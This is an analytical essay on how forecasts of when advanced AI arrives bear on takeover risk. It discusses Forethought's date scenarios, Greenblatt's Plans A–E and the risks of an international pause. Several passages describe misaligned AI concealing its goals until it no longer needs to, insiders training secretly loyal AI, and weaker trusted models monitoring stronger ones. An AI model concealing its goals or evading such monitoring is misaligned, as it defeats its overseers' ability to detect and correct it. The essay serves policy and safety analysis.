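Suppose two forecasters predict that AI will automate coding by 2028. One expects AI takeover to follow, and the other expects people to stay in control. If the prediction comes true, both will deserve more trust than someone who expected AI to stall, but the result will give no reason to favour one over the other. To compare their forecasts, they would have to find a question they disagree about that will be settled before the final outcome, such as whether researchers can still detect deception in the most capable models.

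A good record on early milestones still suggests sound judgement, and rapid progress makes the "no takeoff" ending less likely. But people become good at predicting benchmark scores and revenue partly because they learn within a year whether they were right, and they get no such feedback on their predictions of how a takeoff would end. Kokotajlo's success in forecasting chips and chatbots is therefore only weak evidence that he is right about what a misaligned superintelligence would do. The panels' failures in forecasting benchmarks are equally weak evidence that their estimates of extinction risk are too low.

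Forecasts of doom are hard to score, even when they give a near date. Williams's reported 70% chance of doom within three years will look too high if nothing terrible has happened by late 2029, but serious new regulation or a coordinated slowdown before then would leave the forecast untested. A forecast of 10% over a century is consistent with almost any run of good years, and if extinction does happen, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

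## How uncertainty about dates affects conclusions about endings

Forecasters revise their dates for advanced AI several times a year. A later date is good news about the outcome only if bad endings are less likely when advanced AI arrives late than when it arrives early, though people often take any delay as good news.

### The weighting rule

The rule for combining dates and endings comes from basic probability theory. Take each possible arrival date, multiply the chance of that date by the chance that the ending would follow if AI arrived then, and add up the results:

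P(ending) = sum over all dates of P(date) × P(ending | date).

Suppose that "arrival" means the full automation of AI research, and that anything before 2032 counts as early. A forecaster thinks AI takeover is 60% likely after an early arrival and 30% likely after a late one. If she gives an early arrival a 70% chance, her total is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%.

Progress then disappoints her, and she lowers the chance of an early arrival to 40%. Her new total is

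0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%.

She now expects AI to arrive late instead of early, but her probability of takeover has fallen by only nine points. If she had put takeover at 50% in both cases, changing her dates would not have changed the total. The change in the total equals the probability that moves from one period to the other, times the gap between her two conditional probabilities of takeover, here 0.3 × 30 points. People who argue about whether a later date makes the future safer are arguing about the size of that gap.

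In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding about a year and a half earlier. Suppose this shifted 15% of his probability from later dates to earlier ones, and he thinks takeover is 20 percentage points more likely after an early arrival than a late one. His estimated chance of takeover should then have risen by three percentage points, an increase much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate.

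The weights also have to include the chance that AI never gets that far. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave about a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050, according to the AI Futures Project. A forecaster who thinks takeover has a 45% chance whenever such AI arrives would put the overall chance of takeover at 44% if she gave a 2% chance that it never arrives, and at 36% if she gave a 20% chance. Evidence about whether AI will ever automate its own research would therefore change her forecast even if she thinks the arrival date has no effect on the outcome.

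The calculation assumes that evidence about when AI will arrive doesn't change the probability of each ending for a given arrival date, but it often does. If a company finds a training method that brings AI two years closer but makes the AI's reasoning unreadable, an early arrival becomes both more likely and more dangerous.

### Reasons to think the date hardly matters

A company whose rival is two months behind has the same reason to keep going in 2035 as in 2028, and an AI with the wrong goals has the same reason to hide them. Kokotajlo makes this point in a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He worries about failures that become obvious only after it is too late to fix them, because an AI that understands its situation can conceal its goals until it no longer needs to. More years of ordinary testing would not necessarily expose such a failure. Whoever commands enough loyal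 AI can also do without human soldiers and officials, whenever that AI arrives.

The AI Futures Project wrote a scenario in which a chief executive becomes ruler of the world. It uses the dates of *AI 2027* to be concrete, but the team writes that "the core dynamics should transfer to other timelines and takeoff scenarios". Veld said much the same about his scenario of competing AI systems.

An executive could plausibly train an AI to be secretly loyal to him in any year, if he had the access and nobody could detect it. But the scenario also needs four conditions: alignment succeeds in time, other people cannot reliably check an AI's goals, one company has a commanding lead, and its chief executive wants power. The likelihood of each could change with the date. Kokotajlo doubts that any company will have as large a lead as OpenBrain has in the scenario. The team also thinks a takeover by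 a chief executive is less likely if solving alignment requires a government-run slowdown, because officials would then be watching what happens inside the company.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the date could matter. Suppose the chance of a commanding lead is 60% at an early date and 30% at a late one, the chance of hiding the AI's loyalty is 80% and then 50%, the chance of successful alignment is 40% and then 60%, and the chance that the executive wants power is 20% at both dates. If the scenario requires all four and they are independent, its probability is 3.8% at the early date and 1.8% at the late one, so the same sequence of events is about half as likely if it happens later.

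Conditions could also get worse with time. If American and Chinese companies are evenly matched by 2035, each will have more reason to cut corners than a company with a comfortable lead has today. So the argument from unchanging mechanisms shows only that every ending remains possible at a later date. Its supporters would also need to show that the conditions stay as likely as they are now, or that changes in them cancel out.

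### What another decade might change

The most detailed comparison of dates is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note on three scenarios in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, a leading American company probably does it, mainly by improving software, in a world much like the present one, where few industries other than software have adopted AI widely and no binding international agreement covers the most powerful systems. By 2035, governments and businesses would have had years of practice with AI at today's level or better. By 2045, researchers would have had almost two decades more to work on safety than in the 2027 scenario, but China would be about as likely as the United States to be in the lead.

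Forethought thinks takeover is probably less likely at the later dates, because more people and money would have gone into preventing it and progress in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity might help. It also expects a later takeoff to be slower, which would make a dangerous AI easier to contain. The most practical ways of containing one rely on weaker, more trusted models to monitor it, help train it and protect important systems from it. These methods work less well if the new AI is far more capable than the trusted models.

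There is a serious argument that a later takeoff could be riskier. Current AI learns first from an enormous amount of human writing, so it understands human values fairly well before its developers train it to act on them. If a different method replaced this one by 2035, such as training AI from scratch to win strategy games, the result might be much harder to align. Forethought considers this argument and still expects a lower risk at later dates, but it does not estimate the chance of takeover for each date.

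It does estimate the chance of rule by a small group, which it defines as fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all of the world's resources. Assuming that AI does not take over, one of its researchers guesses how likely each country is to gain a decisive advantage, and then how likely that advantage is to end in rule by a small group. The second guess is about 50% for China at every date. For the United States, it falls from 22% in 2027 to 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045, because a slower takeoff and a better-prepared world would make coups harder.

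| AI research automated in | China gains a decisive advantage | The US gains a decisive advantage | Small-group rule through China | Small-group rule through the US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 85% | 5% | 19% | 24% |
| 2035 | 30% | 55% | 15% | 5.5% | 20.5% |
| 2045 | 50% | 35% | 25% | 2.5% | 27.5% |

The total danger hardly depends on the date, but its main source changes. In 2027, about four-fifths of the danger comes from a coup in the United States, and in 2045 about nine-tenths comes from a Chinese victory. A government that looked only at the total might conclude that it could prepare the same way for any date. A second researcher's estimates follow the same pattern but are lower, at about 20%, 13.5% and 20%.

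The result depends heavily on the 50% figure for China, which is a guess. If it were 25%, the totals would be about 21% in 2027, 13% in 2035 and 15% in 2045, and both later dates would look clearly better than 2027.

Both researchers then multiply these estimates by three others to get the chance of a nearly ideal future if AI does not take over. These cover avoiding war and pandemics, putting people with good enough values in power, and reflecting well on those values. The first researcher's results are 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, although the note's own entries for 2045 multiply to 0.16. The second researcher's results are about 0.04, 0.07 and 0.04. Both therefore favor 2035, but they say they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day.

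### Does the safety come from time or from effort?

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, published some of the most widely separated estimates of takeover risk. A co-author of *AI 2040*, he described five levels of effort, from a major international project to almost none:

| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in close international cooperation | About ten years and a slow, controlled takeoff |
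| B | The US government | A lead of one to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team in a company that gives it little support | A limited share of the computing power |
| E | Hardly anyone | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Plan A has ten years of delay, but it also has far more political will than Plan E, meaning that governments and companies are more willing to give up profits and advantages for safety. We can't tell from these two figures how much of the 68-point difference comes from the delay and how much from the political will.

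To separate the effects of time and effort, one would need to know the risk with plenty of time but little effort, and the risk with little time but great effort. In the table below, 75% and 7% are Greenblatt's estimates, and the other two figures are invented.

| | Almost no extra time | Ten extra years |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no effort | 75% | 60% |
| Great effort and cooperation | 35% | 7% |

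If the extra time is counted first, it lowers the risk by 15 points and effort lowers it by another 53. If effort is counted first, it lowers the risk by 40 points and time lowers it by another 28. Extra time reduces the risk more when people use it well, so no single number measures its contribution. If the date slips by ten years but nobody tries any harder, the risk in this example falls only to 60%, not to 7%.

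How much people can do in ten years also depends on when those years come. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a few months would probably be too short to solve alignment, and that even a decade probably would be if only humans did the research. He thinks success is more plausible if a decade is long enough to produce trustworthy human-level AI researchers, because a billion of them, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, might finish the work in a few years. A decade would therefore be much more useful after such AI exists than before.

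Greenblatt advises concentrating on Plans C and D, in which the leaders and staff of AI companies matter most. This is consistent with thinking Plan A much safer, because a small improvement in a likely situation can be worth more than a large improvement in an unlikely one.

### How a delay could make things worse

Some sympathetic readers of the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios previewed in July 2026, have asked what happens if the delay fails. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the proposal to holding a fire outside a city while filling the city with wood. The proposed deal would halt software progress just short of an intelligence explosion in about 2030, but companies would continue to build data centres. The world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

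The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 5² = 25 times as fast as it would have been without a deal, and if it collapsed in 2040, 5⁴ = 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would last about two weeks in 2033, or 14 hours in 2040. The 14-hour figure is hard to believe, because some steps in building and testing a new model take time however many chips a company has. But even two weeks would be too short for most governments to respond.

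Unused algorithms would accumulate along with chips. Companies would publish new algorithms that the participating governments considered too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the deal could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start their own intelligence explosion, and any of them might break the deal first for fear that another was about to.

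How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of takeover at 60% with no deal, 5% if a deal holds and 70% if it fails. The deal then lowers the risk if its chance of holding is above about 15%. An optimist puts the risk at only 10% with no deal, because she expects a chip shortage to prevent an intelligence explosion. She puts it at 5% if a deal holds, but 40% if the deal fails after chips have become plentiful. On her figures, the deal lowers the risk only if its chance of holding is above about 86%. The two could therefore agree on how reliable the deal would be and still disagree about whether to sign it.

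In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander also argues against delaying too long, partly because agreements between rivals break down over time. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, and he notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. A treaty with a 5% chance of failing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty.

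Secret projects are another problem. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% and used them for the most dangerous research possible would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, until a university's computers could train an AI that today would require a data centre the size of a small city. At that point inspectors could not find every dangerous project. And while the world waited for AI, it would still face the risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a friendly superintelligence might have prevented.

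Forethought's comparison of dates suggests that this last drawback is fairly small. Its two researchers put the chance of avoiding such catastrophes at 97% and 98.5% if companies automate AI research in 2027, and at 95% and 95.5% if they do so in 2045. A delay of 18 years therefore lowers the chance by two or three percentage points, though the first researcher describes the numbers behind the lower estimates as guesses.

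These are reasons to end a delay eventually, but they don't show that the first few years would do harm. Suppose that takeover risk starts at 40% and each year of careful work removes a tenth of what remains, while every year of delay adds one point of risk from other causes. The first year removes four points and adds one, so total risk falls by three points. The gain shrinks each year, and after 14 years another year would add more risk than it removes. If each year of delay adds two points instead, this happens after seven years. Alexander reaches a similar conclusion without this calculation, and thinks the world should get what it wants from the deal within a decade or two.

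### Could a broken deal return the world to where it started?

*AI 2040* tries to deal with the accumulated chips by making progress reversible. Almost all American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. If either country cheated, the other would stop the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres, returning both to roughly where they were before the deal.

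Forethought doubts that this threat would work. A country that secretly started an explosion might finish it, or copy its new models elsewhere, before anyone reacted. More importantly, the other country might decide not to react. If the United States cheated, China could carry out the threat, and both countries would lose their data centres, or it could keep its own and join the race. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, but here the same fear would discourage the honest country from punishing the cheat. The honest country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheat from rebuilding, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

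One suggested remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems decide, without human approval, to bomb the data centres of any country that breaks the treaty. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also give AI control over an act of war years before 2040, the plan's estimate of when people will have good grounds for trusting it with such decisions.

Another possibility is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. A broken deal would then be less dangerous because there would be fewer chips to race with. Governments could also change their minds more easily, since allowing new factories is simpler than persuading people to demolish existing ones. But stolen software is easier to smuggle than a data centre. Running large models that reason in readable text is also probably a safer way to make AI more capable than inventing compact models that don't. Forethought leans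 towards starting with software, without much confidence, and is broadly sympathetic to Plan A despite its objections to the plan.

Forethought also worries that Plan A could lead to a single global dictator if the deal failed. The plan would let China nearly catch up in computing power and share in all the published algorithms, so China would be much more likely to win a race that followed. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

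According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan also allows governments to extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Extending it would be sensible if the alternative were to release a dangerous superintelligence on schedule. But a longer pause gives the treaty more time to fail and hidden projects more time to catch up, so governments might become unable to keep waiting even though the plan still allows it.

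### A late date, a chosen delay and a slow takeoff

People use the word "later" for situations that have quite different effects on endings:

| | Why there is more time | What safety researchers can study | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late date | Research proves harder, or money or chips run short | Ordinary AI, which may not resemble what comes later | Few people feel any urgency |
| Chosen delay | Governments or companies hold back AI that they could build | AI close to automating its own research | Someone cheats, or the agreement collapses |
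| Slow takeoff | Progress takes years even after AI automates research | AI at or above human level in research | Competition pushes people to hand over too much |

AI could arrive on the same date in very different worlds. If a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of advanced chips, AI might arrive ten years later than expected, with the great powers less able to cooperate than before. If the United States and China signed a treaty instead, AI could arrive in the same year after a decade of joint inspections. A forecaster who learned only that AI would arrive in 2040 should give some weight to both cases.

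Judging a proposed delay by how well things go in scenarios where AI arrives late could overstate the delay's benefits. In some of those scenarios, AI arrives late because unusually competent governments agreed to slow it down, and such governments would have handled an early arrival better too. Their competence would account for part of the good results, so a treaty that less competent governments signed reluctantly might do far less good.

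A slow takeoff can begin at any date. Superintelligence could arrive in 2036 after either a slow takeoff or a fast one. If AI automated research in 2028 and took eight years to become superintelligent, people would spend those years with AI capable enough to reveal real problems and help solve them. If AI automated research in 2036 and became superintelligent within a month, people would have had eight more years to prepare before research was automated, but almost no chance to find out whether their preparations worked.

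### Do early dates and fast takeoffs go together?

If early arrival usually means a fast takeoff, a forecaster can infer something about endings from the date, even if endings depend only on takeoff speed. In the AI Futures Project's model, simulations with early dates do tend to have fast takeoffs. Kokotajlo suspects that later arrival might instead mean a faster takeoff, because companies would have far more chips by then.

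Forethought gives two reasons for favoring the simulation results. First, if each improvement in AI is difficult, slow or expensive to make, AI will take longer both to reach human level and to surpass it. Second, AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Software is the quickest of these to improve and probably the first that AI will automate, so early intelligence explosions would come mostly from better software, while later ones would depend more on building factories.

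Suppose that takeover is 60% likely after a fast takeoff and 20% likely after a slow one, and that the date affects the risk only through takeoff speed. If 60% of early takeoffs are fast and only 30% of late ones are, the risk is 44% after an early arrival and 32% after a late one. If Kokotajlo's suspicion is right and 80% of late takeoffs are fast, the risk after a late arrival is 52%. Whether a later date lowers the risk therefore depends partly on how chips and research difficulty affect takeoff speed, which is very uncertain in the growth models.

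Even if late takeoffs do tend to be slower, a treaty that postponed AI would not necessarily slow the takeoff. In Forethought's first argument, the difficulty of research makes takeoff both later and slower. A treaty would delay AI without making research any harder. If it also let chips accumulate, the eventual takeoff might be faster than it would have been without the treaty.

### Which decisions depend on the date

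Many precautions make sense regardless of when AI arrives. The AI Futures Project thinks a government that took the problem seriously could prevent insiders from making AI secretly loyal to them, and that this would be much easier than preventing misalignment. The government would need to make AI companies disclose what they are doing, and to monitor all their employees, including the chief executive, in ways none of them could disable. Whistleblower protection and better records of where chips go are similarly useful whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2038.

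Equipment for checking what data centres are doing is also worth developing early, even for people who expect a late takeoff. Alexander says the equipment would take one or two years to get ready, so a government that waited for a crisis might have to negotiate without it. Kokotajlo's team puts the initial cost at a few billion dollars, plus roughly 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. That is a lot to spend if no takeoff ever happens, but not much for governments that think a takeoff has even a modest chance of ending badly.

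Other choices depend heavily on the date. Forethought points out that supporting a promising candidate for a state legislature makes little sense if AI research will be automated by the end of 2027, since she would need years to reach an office with influence over AI. Teaching high-school students about AI safety and helping to build a community of safety researchers in China also take a long time to produce results. Detailed plans that use only existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI arrives soon. Shares in today's leading AI companies are also a better way to fund safety work if AI arrives soon, because other companies may have overtaken them by 2035.

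People with different skills may reasonably prepare for different dates. Forethought suggests that experienced researchers who can start immediately should focus on scenarios where AI arrives early, when few others will be available to do the work. Donors can probably do more good if AI arrives around 2035, because new organisations need time to grow before they can spend large sums well. Forethought tentatively favors even later dates for people who want to improve the future that follows if AI does not take over, for example by preventing coups, because takeover is less likely if AI arrives later.

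A funder can choose between projects without knowing exactly when AI will arrive. For example, an urgent project might be worth 10 if AI arrives early and 4 if it arrives late, while a slower project might be worth nothing if AI arrives early and 9 if it arrives late. The urgent project is better if the chance of an early arrival is above one in three. Funders who put that chance at 40% and 80% would both choose it, so they wouldn't need to agree on dates.

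The decision about when to start an international pause is much more sensitive to dates. If a treaty begins a year before AI can automate research, safety researchers can work with very capable systems for nearly all the time it is in force. If it begins fifteen years too early and has a 5% chance of failing each year, it has less than an even chance of still being in force when those systems are developed. But governments that wait until they are sure of the date may have no time left to negotiate, so they have good reason to prepare the inspections and draft the terms well before they agree to a pause.
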